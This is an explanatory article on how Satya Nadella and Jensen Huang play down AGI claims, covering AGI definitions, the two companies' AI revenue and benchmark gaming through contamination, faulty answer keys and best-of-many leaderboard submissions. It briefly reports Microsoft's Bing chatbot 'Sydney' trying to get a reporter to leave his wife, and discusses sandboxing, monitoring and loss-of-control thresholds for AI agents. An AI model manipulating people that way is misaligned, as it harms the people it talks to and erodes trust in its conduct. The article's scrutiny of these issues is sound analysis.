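# Big-tech chief executives who dismiss AGI claims: Nadella, Huang and the money behind AI

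## What AGI means and where Microsoft and Nvidia stand in the AI business

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition. Even so, AI companies raise money on the promise of AGI, and for some years a contract between two of them gave the term legal force.

Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia both earn a great deal from AI, and their chief executives, Satya Nadella and Jensen Huang, have both played down AGI as a milestone. In February 2025 Nadella called self-declared AGI milestones "benchmark hacking" and proposed judging AI by economic growth instead. Huang has said for years that the date of AGI depends on its definition, and in 2026 he said it had been achieved but called such milestones senseless. Their objections may be sound, because the term is vague, or may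 be convenient for executives with products to sell. Judging this requires knowing what people mean by AGI and how each company makes its money.

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 conference paper that few people noticed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, came up with the same phrase independently in the early 2000s. His collaborator Ben Goertzel wanted a name for systems that could handle many kinds of problem, since the machine-learning programs of the day could each do only one task. Goertzel's definition, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding" and the ability to solve a variety of complex problems, but didn't specify what was reasonable or which problems counted. That was good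 enough to mark off a research programme. It works much less well for companies that have made building AGI their goal, as DeepMind did in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, because it doesn't make clear when they have succeeded.

### Four kinds of definition

The best-known economic definition comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a demanding standard, since a system that only matched people, or that needed close supervision, would not meet it. But the Charter gives no way to measure "most", which could refer to occupations, hours or wages, and each measure would set a different threshold. OpenAI has also used other wording. Its undated page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a phrase that does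 not mention work.

Test-based definitions go back to Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed calling a machine intelligent if a judge, chatting by text, could not reliably tell it from a person. A chatbot named Eugene Goostman passed such a test in a live competition in 2014, though it lacked most other human abilities. Later definitions use the exams people take at school and work. *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) compared ChatGPT and its rivals Claude and Gemini with human literacy and education levels and concluded that they still fell short. Exams already exist and everyone knows what a pass is, but examiners wrote them for people and so could take many abilities for granted. Someone who passes the bar exam can also remember a client's name the next week, but a machine that passes may not be able to.

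Cognitive definitions try to fix this by testing the whole range of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by a team under Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. The team took its list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built over a century by analysing which test results rise and fall together. It then gave AI systems the kinds of test that psychologists give people. Google DeepMind researchers proposed something similar in March 2026. Under their proposal, an AI would have to reach the human median on ten faculties, including perception, memory, attention and social cognition, measured against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary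 education. The median adult in that sample is not the same as a "well-educated adult", so an AI could in principle meet DeepMind's standard but not Hendrycks's.

Both teams found that AI models have a "jagged" profile, far above most people in some abilities and far below them in others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper that sorts AGI definitions into families and grades them, notes that the models of 2024 and 2025 failed the cognitive definitions because of this unevenness, and that storing long-term memories was a prominent weakness. It grades the cognitive approach highly for its well-tested methods and precise comparison group, but finds one gap in that the definition does not state whether a system passes if it performs well only when a person prompts it.

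*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) raises a more basic objection. It argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful sense, so human abilities are too narrow a template for general intelligence. The paper favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. That may well be the better measure of intelligence, but it less obviously shows whether a machine can do what people can do, which is what most people want to know about AGI.

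Financial definitions of AGI use a sum of money as the threshold instead of a level of ability. The famous example is the 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, which set the threshold at about $100 billion in profit, according to documents that Willison (2026) discusses in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

To see how much these definitions differ, suppose a company sells law firms and hospitals a program that answers questions in text. The program passes the bar exam and the medical licensing exam with higher marks than nearly all human candidates. But it retains nothing from one session to the next, cannot learn a new procedure through practice, and starts a task only when a person assigns it. The company makes $2 billion a year from it.

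If AGI means passing professional exams, this program is AGI. It fails the cognitive definition, which requires human-level ability in every area, because its memory is far too weak. It also fails the Charter's definition, because it is not autonomous and law and medicine are a small part of the economy. And it falls far short of the $100 billion profit that the financial definition requires. But if its main competitor collapsed, the company raised its prices, and hospitals all over the world signed up, profits could pass that threshold. The same program, with no change to its code, would then be AGI on the financial definition.

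### Benchmarks and benchmark gaming

Most claims of progress towards AGI rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. If a benchmark has 1,000 mathematics problems worth one point each, a model that solves 870 of them scores 87%. The score matters as evidence of how well the model does mathematics in general, beyond those particular problems.

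Benchmark gaming means raising a test score without a matching gain in the ability it is meant to measure. The crudest method is to train a model on the test questions. This can also happen by accident, since developers train models on vast amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are published. Researchers call the presence of test questions in training data "contamination". A developer can also tune a system to the quirks of one test, or publish only its best results.

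It can be hard to distinguish gaming a benchmark from making progress, as in an August 2026 dispute over ARC-AGI-3. This is the latest in a series of benchmarks from the machine-learning researcher François Chollet, who holds that intelligence lies in how efficiently a system learns new skills. The benchmark places an AI system in an unfamiliar game on a 64-by-64 grid with a few keys to press, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal itself. Nvidia announced a score of 100%. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), Nvidia had added two pieces of software to Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic: a memory that persists when the model's working context fills up, and a supervisor that detects when the model is repeating itself without progress and prompts it to try another strategy. With these additions, the score rose from 30.16%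 to 100%, though the model itself was unchanged.

A little over three hours later, Chollet objected that Nvidia had run its system on the public demonstration games, and that 100% on those is not 100% on the benchmark. Developers can study public games and adjust their software until it beats them, so the score cannot show how much of the gain would carry over to games they had never seen. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure how well a system learns such unfamiliar games. Nvidia's additions of a lasting memory and a check against repetition are still real improvements, of a kind that would help with many long tasks.

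### How Microsoft and Nvidia make money from AI

Microsoft invests in OpenAI, rents it computing power and sells its models. It put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and agreed to add $10 billion in 2023; the technology news site GeekWire puts the total at $13.8 billion. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of its for-profit company. Microsoft (2025) valued that stake at roughly $135 billion, nearly ten times what it had paid. OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business.

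Microsoft and OpenAI revised their terms again in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) says it remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner and may use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, though other companies can now obtain the same rights. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, a figure that Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, took from the company's annual filing. In the next three months it recorded another $10 billion, about 11% of its total revenue for the quarter. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, notes that this was more than the company made from either Xbox or search and advertising. Microsoft does not publish its margin on the OpenAI business, so its profit from OpenAI is unknown. Azure as a whole grew by 48%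 from the same quarter a year earlier, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results.

Microsoft now relies on a mixture of its own models and those of several other companies, and it also owns part of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Axios reported a $3.2 billion gain on that stake in a single quarter (*Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually*, 2026). Nadella therefore has reason to want businesses to pay for AI in general, and somewhat less reason than in 2023 to care whether OpenAI gets to AGI first.

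Nvidia is one step further back in the supply chain. It designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Nearly every frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) uses them. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, unveiled in September 2026, on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and has 400,000 more on the way, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6* (Revell, 2026). Nvidia also invests in some of the labs that buy its chips. By March 2026 it was worth more than $4 trillion.

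Nvidia sells to almost all the competitors, so it can prosper whichever of them wins, as long as they keep buying. That financial interest makes people suspicious of Huang's remarks about AGI, as in TechSpot's article *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. But it is hard to predict from this interest what he will say. A chip seller can gain by saying that AGI is here, which makes its chips look powerful, or that it is years away, which gives customers a reason to keep buying.

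### Who says AGI is near, and who dislikes the term

Most of the bold forecasts have come from the people who build the models or pay for them. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) collected several. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, thought AGI might come in 2025 or 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the world was "on the cusp" of it. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in April 2025 that it was three to five years away. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected that "powerful AI", a phrase he uses because he dislikes the term AGI, could arrive by 2027.

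In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI". He also told Bloomberg News that month that AGI had "become a very sloppy term", in an interview that PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* summarises. OpenAI had by then drawn up five levels of progress to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI, and Altman said that for each level one could find people who would call it AGI.

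His best-known comment dates from August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, when CNBC asked him whether the model brought AGI any closer. "I think it's not a super useful term," he answered (CNBC, quoted in Newsio, 2025), because different companies and people define it differently. He added that one popular definition, an AI that does a significant amount of the world's work, keeps shifting because the nature of work keeps changing. The important thing, in his view, was the continuing exponential growth in what models can do.

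Critics doubted Altman's motives. GPT-5 had disappointed many users, so OpenAI had reason to change the subject. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told Goldman that Altman was trying to avoid regulation while building more powerful systems. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, instead criticized people who keep using the term. He told CNBC that AGI was a distraction that people promote when they need to raise astonishing amounts of money. But Altman had called the yes-or-no question about AGI too coarse as early as November 2024, before GPT-5 was released.

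OpenAI's April 2026 statement of principles put less weight on AGI than its Charter had, as heise noted in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). But Altman still uses the term, and in an interview published in August 2026 he gave the end of that year as his date for reaching AGI.

### What AI can do in December 2026

As of December 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents, using tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and it writes most of the code at the leading labs. More than a billion people use it. The labs' methods for monitoring their models and making them behave as intended are still imperfect.

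## Nadella's February 2025 remark that AGI milestones are "benchmark hacking"

Satya Nadella made the remark in *Satya Nadella — Microsoft's AGI plan & quantum breakthrough* (2025), an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast released on 19 February. Microsoft had just announced a quantum-computing chip and an AI model that generates video games, and parts of the conversation are about those. But the host, Dwarkesh Patel, came back to AGI several times, and near the end he asked Nadella outright whether he thought it was a real thing.

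In the weeks before Nadella's remark, Altman had written that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and, as Time reported, was beginning to turn to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. OpenAI employees posted teasers about new models, and rumours spread that the company had secretly achieved AGI. On 20 January Altman denied it and told fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold, according to Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*. Since the company that seemed most likely to claim an AGI milestone had just denied reaching one, Nadella was objecting more to a kind of announcement that many people expected than to any that a company had made.

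### The question and the answer

Three weeks before the interview, Microsoft (2025) reported in *Microsoft Cloud and AI strength drives second quarter results* that its AI revenue had passed $13 billion a year, up 175%. In the transcript, which he published as *Satya Nadella*, Patel estimated that on this trend the figure would reach $130 billion in about four years, though growth of 175% a year would get there in under two and a half. He asked what Microsoft would do with that much machine intelligence, and whether revenue on that scale would require AGI.

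Setting aside Microsoft's revenue, Nadella said that if intelligence is about to become cheap and abundant, the first sign should be faster GDP growth. He thought the industry was getting ahead of itself "with all this AGI hype", and said that people who compare AI to the Industrial Revolution should be able to point to growth on that scale. He expected the big winners to be the industries that use AI, and said tech companies would do fine once those industries became more productive. "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking to me," he said. His own benchmark was a world economy growing at 10%.

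Nadella's "us" fairly includes Microsoft, whose own researchers had put out a paper claiming that OpenAI's GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, as Goldman recalls. "Benchmark hacking" is a slightly odd phrase, since a company could declare AGI without citing any benchmark. Nadella seems to have meant that such a declaration is like gaming a test, because the company picks the target, hits it and announces a success without anything having to change outside the company.

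### The argument, step by step

Nadella spent only a few sentences on the point, so most of the reasoning behind it comes from other parts of the interview. It runs roughly like this:

1. A company that announces it has reached AGI has chosen the definition and marked its own work.
2. Even an honest benchmark result describes a model. Users gain nothing from it until they change how they work.
3. If many users do gain, productivity rises and the wider economy grows faster.
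4. So an announcement that comes before any of this proves little.

Step 1 is right, but it is only an objection to self-certification. An outside examiner could meet that objection without anyone giving up on the idea of AGI.

Nadella's best support for step 2 is a story about office work. Before personal computers, he told Patel, a multinational company made its forecasts by fax. Somebody turned the faxes into a memo, people added their numbers, and the forecast was ready perhaps just in time for the next quarter. Then someone thought of emailing an Excel spreadsheet for colleagues to fill in, and the whole process changed. He expects AI to require the same reworking of sales, finance and supply chains. He also compares AI to lean manufacturing, a method of continually removing waste from production. As with the spreadsheet, having the method was easier than learning to apply it, which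 took managers time.

Three months later, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a similar argument at length in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which made sense as a goal because an explosion leaves no doubt that the bomb works and its effect on the war was immediate. They expect AGI to be neither as unmistakable nor as immediate in its effects. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread through the economy, because businesses had to develop products, train staff and reorganise around them. They conclude that a company's declaration of AGI gives businesses and policymakers no reason to do anything differently. They are also blunter than Nadella about motive. AI companies have loudly promised AGI within a few years, and part of their valuation may rest on that promise,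 so they have enormous incentives to call some near-future system AGI.

Steps 2 and 3 support the conclusion but also weaken it. If companies take years to reorganise around AI, its abilities will show up in growth figures years late. Suppose a lab builds a system that can do all of the lab's own research, and keeps it in-house, so growth doesn't change. On Nadella's reasoning, an announcement by the lab would prove little, yet the system's existence would be one of the most important facts about the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this. They doubt that AI will improve itself without limit, but admit they could be wrong. They want early-warning systems for that possibility, though they don't think any definition of AGI would serve as one.

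A company's declaration that it has reached AGI is weak evidence that the economy is about to change. It could still be decent evidence of what a model can do, if the company published its tests and let outsiders repeat them.

### Who gains, and whether supply can outrun demand

Patel immediately asked why Microsoft was spending $80 billion on data centres and not $800 billion if Nadella really thought 10% growth was possible. In a world economy of about $100 trillion, that growth would mean an extra $10 trillion of output every year.

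Nadella answered that supply and demand have to match eventually. He said a company that builds and hypes capacity without working out how customers will benefit can "go off the rails completely". So he watches revenue from inference, which means running trained models for users, to judge whether past capital spending has led to demand. Spending and demand need not match at every moment, but he wants some proof of the link before he invests again. When Patel pointed out that the builders of the railways hadn't waited for ticket sales, Nadella replied that "there was a lot of money lost".

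He also predicted that the industry would overbuild. Companies and governments would race to add computing power, prices would fall, and Microsoft would be glad to rent the surplus in 2027 and 2028. He didn't think this would be a disaster, because cheaper computing brings in new customers. In India, he said, Microsoft had sold little database software when it sold licences, but its cloud business there had grown far bigger than its server business ever was.

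Three weeks before the interview came out, Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft expected to be short of AI capacity that quarter. There was little sign of a glut at Microsoft by the autumn of 2026 either. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, puts its capital spending for the September quarter at $45.2 billion, below the $50 billion or more that the company had forecast. The years Nadella named are still to come, and one company's strong sales can't rule out overbuilding elsewhere.

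Nadella said tech companies won't be the big winners, but earlier in the same interview, when Patel asked where the value in AI would be created, he first named the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud computing services, including Microsoft. He called AI workloads "manna from heaven". An AI agent given a job runs programs that run further programs, so one request can use far more computing power than one person at a keyboard. He was much less sure about the companies that make the models. He argued that corporate buyers insist on having several suppliers and that open-source models will limit the power of closed ones.

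Nadella doesn't expect the first lab to reach AGI to take the whole market, which helps explain why the milestone matters so little to him. Patel objected that an AI which helps build better AIs might entrench its maker's lead. Nadella replied that any model still needs storage and ordinary computing from a cloud provider. That is a good reason to think Microsoft will get paid, but a weaker answer to Patel's objection.

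Nadella's argument is convenient for Microsoft. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"*, Azure's growth depends on many industries adopting AI. Microsoft also stood to lose access to OpenAI's future technology if OpenAI declared AGI. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but Nadella would have had reason to make it even if it were wrong.

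### "Knowledge work" and the "knowledge worker"

Nadella never says in the interview that he doesn't believe in AGI, although its closing chapter is titled "Does Satya Nadella believe in AGI?" and Patel promises in his summary at the top of the transcript to explain why he doesn't. Patel asks him whether something will automate all cognitive labour, "anything anybody can do on a computer". Nadella answers that he has a problem with how people define AGI, because cognitive labour is not a fixed quantity.

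Nadella gives the example of sorting an inbox, which is knowledge work that an AI agent could take over. The knowledge worker would then move up a level and review the three drafts that matter most. Earlier in the interview, he imagines this leading to a new kind of inbox, where a person manages huge numbers of agents that report exceptions and ask for instructions. So he thinks AI may well automate today's knowledge work, but he denies that this removes the worker.

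Patel asked whether AI would ever get to that second, higher task. "It may," Nadella said, but by then there would be a third task. Patel countered that cars still can't go everywhere a horse can, but nobody employs millions of horses any more. Nadella responded that people have valued "cognitive labor" in this narrow sense for only about 200 years, and that humans can do plenty of other things.

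History supports Nadella, since earlier office tools did create new tasks as they removed old ones. But people did the new tasks because the tools couldn't. Patel was asking about a machine that can do anything a person can do on a computer, which could take on the new tasks as soon as they appeared. Nadella gives a reason to think there will always be more work, but not to think that people will do it.

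He comes closer in a passage about wages. A democracy can't remain stable, he says, if capital earns a return and labour earns none, so societies will have to place more value on other kinds of work, such as helping someone with physical therapy. That is a claim about what voters will accept, and it leaves open what AI will be able to do. When Patel asked whether an AI could ever sit on Microsoft's board, Nadella talked instead about an agent that keeps human directors on topic.

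### Safety and legal liability

In a 2017 book, Nadella wrote that people might be "birthing a new species" with no upper limit to its intelligence. Patel read this back to him and asked whether he expected superhuman intelligence during his time as chief executive. Nadella did not answer directly, but said that AI would first have to earn trust and that the law would be the main constraint. Legal systems assume that humans own property, have rights and bear liability, so nobody can deploy a powerful AI today unless a human accepts liability for the harm it does. He conceded that an AI "takeoff", in which AI rapidly improves beyond human control, "may be a real problem", but he thought the courts would become a problem sooner, because no society would accept "AI did that" as an excuse.

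Patel then turned to alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, had tried to get a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. That was funny in a chatbot that thinks for 30 seconds, but Patel wanted to know about agents that run for weeks. Nadella listed three precautions: reserving computing power for alignment research, monitoring AI systems in use as companies monitor software for cyberattacks, and deploying them only where someone can limit their scope. Before an agent could operate freely across a large company, he might want a guarantee that it was sandboxed, or confined to a closed computing environment. Patel pointed out that models with web search were already outside the sandbox. Nadella said that developers could still control where a model's code runs.

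These are sensible precautions, and fear of lawsuits probably slows down a company like Microsoft, but liability has gaps as a general safeguard. It applies after the harm is done, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns. It also works best against defendants that a court can find. Nadella had said earlier in the interview that there would "definitely" be open-source alternatives to the leading models, and anyone can run an open model without involving a large company. When Patel suggested that some country might have laxer laws, Nadella was more optimistic than in his other comments on safety, answering that the world already knows how to deal with rogue states and criminals.

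### How the press read him

Three days after the podcast, Futurism published Tangermann's *Microsoft CEO Admits That AI Is Generating Basically No Value*. It quotes Nadella accurately, but the transcript does not contain the admission in the headline. Nadella said that AI had not yet sped up the growth of whole economies, which is a much weaker claim. Microsoft's $13 billion of AI revenue was about 0.013% of a $100 trillion world economy. Even if every customer had received ten times what they paid in value, the benefit would have been about 0.13% of world output, too little to notice in the growth figures.

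Revenue shows that customers paid, but some may have been experimenting. Still, Nadella clearly thought that AI was useful. He described a doctor using Microsoft's Copilot assistant to plan a meeting about cancer cases, transcribe it and turn it into slides for students. This was a product demonstration, so it illustrates his view but doesn't prove it. Tangermann's stronger point is that Nadella's sober words seemed inconsistent with Microsoft's huge spending.

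Other coverage was closer to the transcript. Windows Central's *Microsoft boss Satya Nadella dismisses AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking"* included the passages on trust, law and sandboxing. The podcaster Nathaniel Whittemore repeated Patel's framing in the title of *Why Microsoft's CEO Doesn't Believe in AGI*, then qualified it by saying that Nadella doesn't believe in AGI in the way others think of it.

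Much of the confusion comes from treating three claims as one: that AGI is poorly defined, that announcements of it are self-serving, and that it is far off.

Nadella plainly made the claim about definitions, and he was not alone. A paper from the same month, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), argues that talk of AGI makes it harder for researchers to set good goals, and that they should pursue several specific goals instead.

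He also came close to calling the announcements self-serving. He used the loaded words "self-claiming" and "hacking", and remarked that few AI companies were talking about their real revenue. In May 2025, according to Windows Central, he complained that the tech industry had become a place for "celebrating ourselves". But he didn't accuse any particular company of dishonesty.

Nadella did not say that AGI is far off or give a date for it, and his one direct comment on whether AI would reach higher-level work was "It may". He did expect the reorganisation of offices and laws around AI to be slow. His evasions may reflect quiet doubt, but people often have a low opinion of the term and high expectations of the technology, as Altman did that January.

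### Why the danger is a separate question

Someone could accept all three claims and still not know whether advanced AI is dangerous. A model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon is dangerous whatever people call it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman much the same about systems smarter than any human, saying "whatever you call this, it's dangerous". A company with a selfish reason to announce a powerful system may really have one. It may also have selfish reasons to keep quiet. Max Tegmark told Goldman that it was smarter for AI companies to talk about AGI only in private, with their investors. And even if AGI is decades away, systems well short of it could do serious harm in the meantime.

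Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, is even more critical of the term AGI than Nadella is. She argued in 2026 that it had become actively unhelpful, because the best AI systems already met some people's definitions and fell well short of others'. She still sees reason for concern, and wants people to name the events that worry them, such as AI that fully automates AI research, or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips.

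Microsoft's own safety policy works in a similar way. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), from the same month as the interview, commits the company to checking its most advanced models for three abilities: helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping with destructive cyberattacks, and completing expert-level tasks without supervision. Staff rate each model from low to critical on each ability. A high or critical rating means further review and safeguards before release, and Microsoft says it will pause development if it can't reduce a risk enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Microsoft and Nvidia.

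These ratings don't depend on whether a model counts as AGI. In Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a model reaches the high level for autonomy if it can do general tasks that would take a person several days, or nearly all coding tasks as well as an expert. The best agents of December 2026 look close to that. The critical level is for models that can automate all AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour, much like the in-house system that would not show up in growth statistics.

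Microsoft also relies on benchmarks here, screening models with tests of reasoning, mathematics, software engineering and other general skills. It uses only tests on which the best models typically score below 70%, to leave room for improvement. Since his own company uses benchmarks as an early warning, Nadella's complaint can't have been about benchmarks as such. But his objection to companies that mark their own work does apply to Microsoft, whose executives make the final decision on whether a model is safe to release. The 2026 version provides for outside evaluators, but Microsoft's own experts decide when to involve them. It also adds loss of human control to the list of dangers, though Microsoft has yet to set any thresholds for it.

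## Whether benchmark scores overstate what AI can do

Nadella used the phrase "benchmark hacking" to criticize AGI announcements. Taken literally, the phrase means that AI models score higher on tests than their abilities justify. Researchers have since checked several of the industry's best-known tests and found inflated scores, but also tests that marked correct answers wrong. In 2026, AI also did well on some tasks that are much harder to game, including paid freelance work and unsolved problems in mathematics.

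### Contamination and faulty answer keys

Contamination is the simplest way for a score to rise without any gain in ability. It happens when a model memorises test answers during training, which doesn't require anyone to cheat. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and a model can solve 60% of questions of that kind. If it has also memorised 200 of the answers, it gets those right along with about 480 of the other 800, and scores 68%. A larger model with the same skill might memorise 400 answers and score 76%, which would look like progress.

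This happened to SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that OpenAI published in August 2024 and that AI companies routinely cited when they released new models. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports in 12 open-source software projects. The model gets the bug report and the code as it stood before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix. It passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests taken from the project's own repair of the bug.

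By February 2026 the test no longer measured the coding ability of leading models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to draw out details they could have learned only in training. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix, down to the line numbers.

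This knowledge affected scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a fix to include a setting called "edit_only", which the problem statement didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting.

Such problems are nearly impossible because the hidden tests used to grade solutions are faulty. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had failed to solve reliably in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests accepted only a function with a particular name, which the problem never gave. Others checked for features the problem didn't mention. One problem described a single bug, but its tests covered three, so a model could fix the described bug and still fail.

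Faulty tests push scores down and contamination pushes them up, but the two effects don't cancel out. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no model can pass them without having seen the answers, a model that hasn't seen them can't score much above 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%. Near that limit, a model that has memorised answers has a big advantage over one that is only good at programming. OpenAI concluded that further gains would mostly reflect exposure to the test, and stopped reporting scores on it. It still thinks the test was a good guide to progress when it was new.

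### Publishing the best of many tries

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site uses these votes to calculate a rating for each model, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the rating they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4.

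The method works even if all the versions are equally good. Each rating rests on a limited number of votes, so it includes some luck. If r₁ to r_N are the measured ratings of N versions, the highest of them will on average be above the average for any single version r_k:

E[max(r₁, …, r_N)] > E[r_k]

If random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating among two identical versions will be about 6 points too high on average, among ten about 15, and among 27 about 20.

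Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. A 17-point lead means winning only about 52% of the votes, and it was well within the margin of error, yet four other models ranked between the two copies. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, as a company would when choosing which one to release. Those scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

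The researchers couldn't see the private ratings of Meta's 27 versions, so they don't know how much Meta gained. Several of them work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site, and they began the study after noticing that visitors were seeing one of Cohere's models less often than rival models. That is a reason to be careful with their wider complaints of favouritism, but it doesn't affect the result with the identical copies.

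### Tuning a model to the test

A company can also train a model to suit the format of a test or the tastes of its judges. Companies whose models appear often on Chatbot Arena collect a large sample of its visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the questions.

To test how much such data helps, the researchers trained three versions of one model on the same amount of material, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of it. On ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the Arena's rankings, the win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with the most. The Arena data did little for other tasks.

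This is gaming because performance doesn't improve elsewhere. Students also raise their marks by practising on past exam papers, which is fine if they learn some physics by doing so. A company could even enter a version tuned for the Arena and sell customers a different one, since the site didn't guarantee that the two matched.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

A benchmark score can mislead even when nobody has gamed it, because the test may measure the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test score supports claims about the ability behind it. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed the construct validity of 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences.

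Most of the benchmarks defined the ability they were meant to test, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Reasoning" and "harmlessness", for example, mean different things to different researchers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers usually can't tell whether a small lead is due to chance.

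AI companies often use AIME, an American mathematics competition, as a benchmark, but an exam designed for people can be a poor test of machines. AIME bans calculators, so the setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model can do well on it and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues also examined GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. When other researchers wrote new questions of the same kind, models did significantly worse on them, which suggests contamination. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they are less comfortable with treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general. When people do that, much of the exaggeration comes from what they claim the score shows.

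The review leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review, including some of the most widely quoted. Many of the weaknesses it found could lower scores as easily as raise them. For instance, about a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a strict format, so a model can lose marks for formatting even when its reasoning is right.

Benchmark design was still a problem in the autumn of 2026. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise eight new benchmark reviews by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and couldn't get enough information to judge the other four.

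### Tests made of real work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids most of these problems. It uses 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did. It succeeds if at least two of three people who compare the results think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

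In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5 and 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some failures were crude. Agents submitted corrupted files, drawings made of basic shapes and, in one case, an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes. Models had been improving fast on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so these results gave sceptics strong evidence that benchmark scores overstate what AI can do.

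The scores then rose quickly. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its successor Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic lists about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

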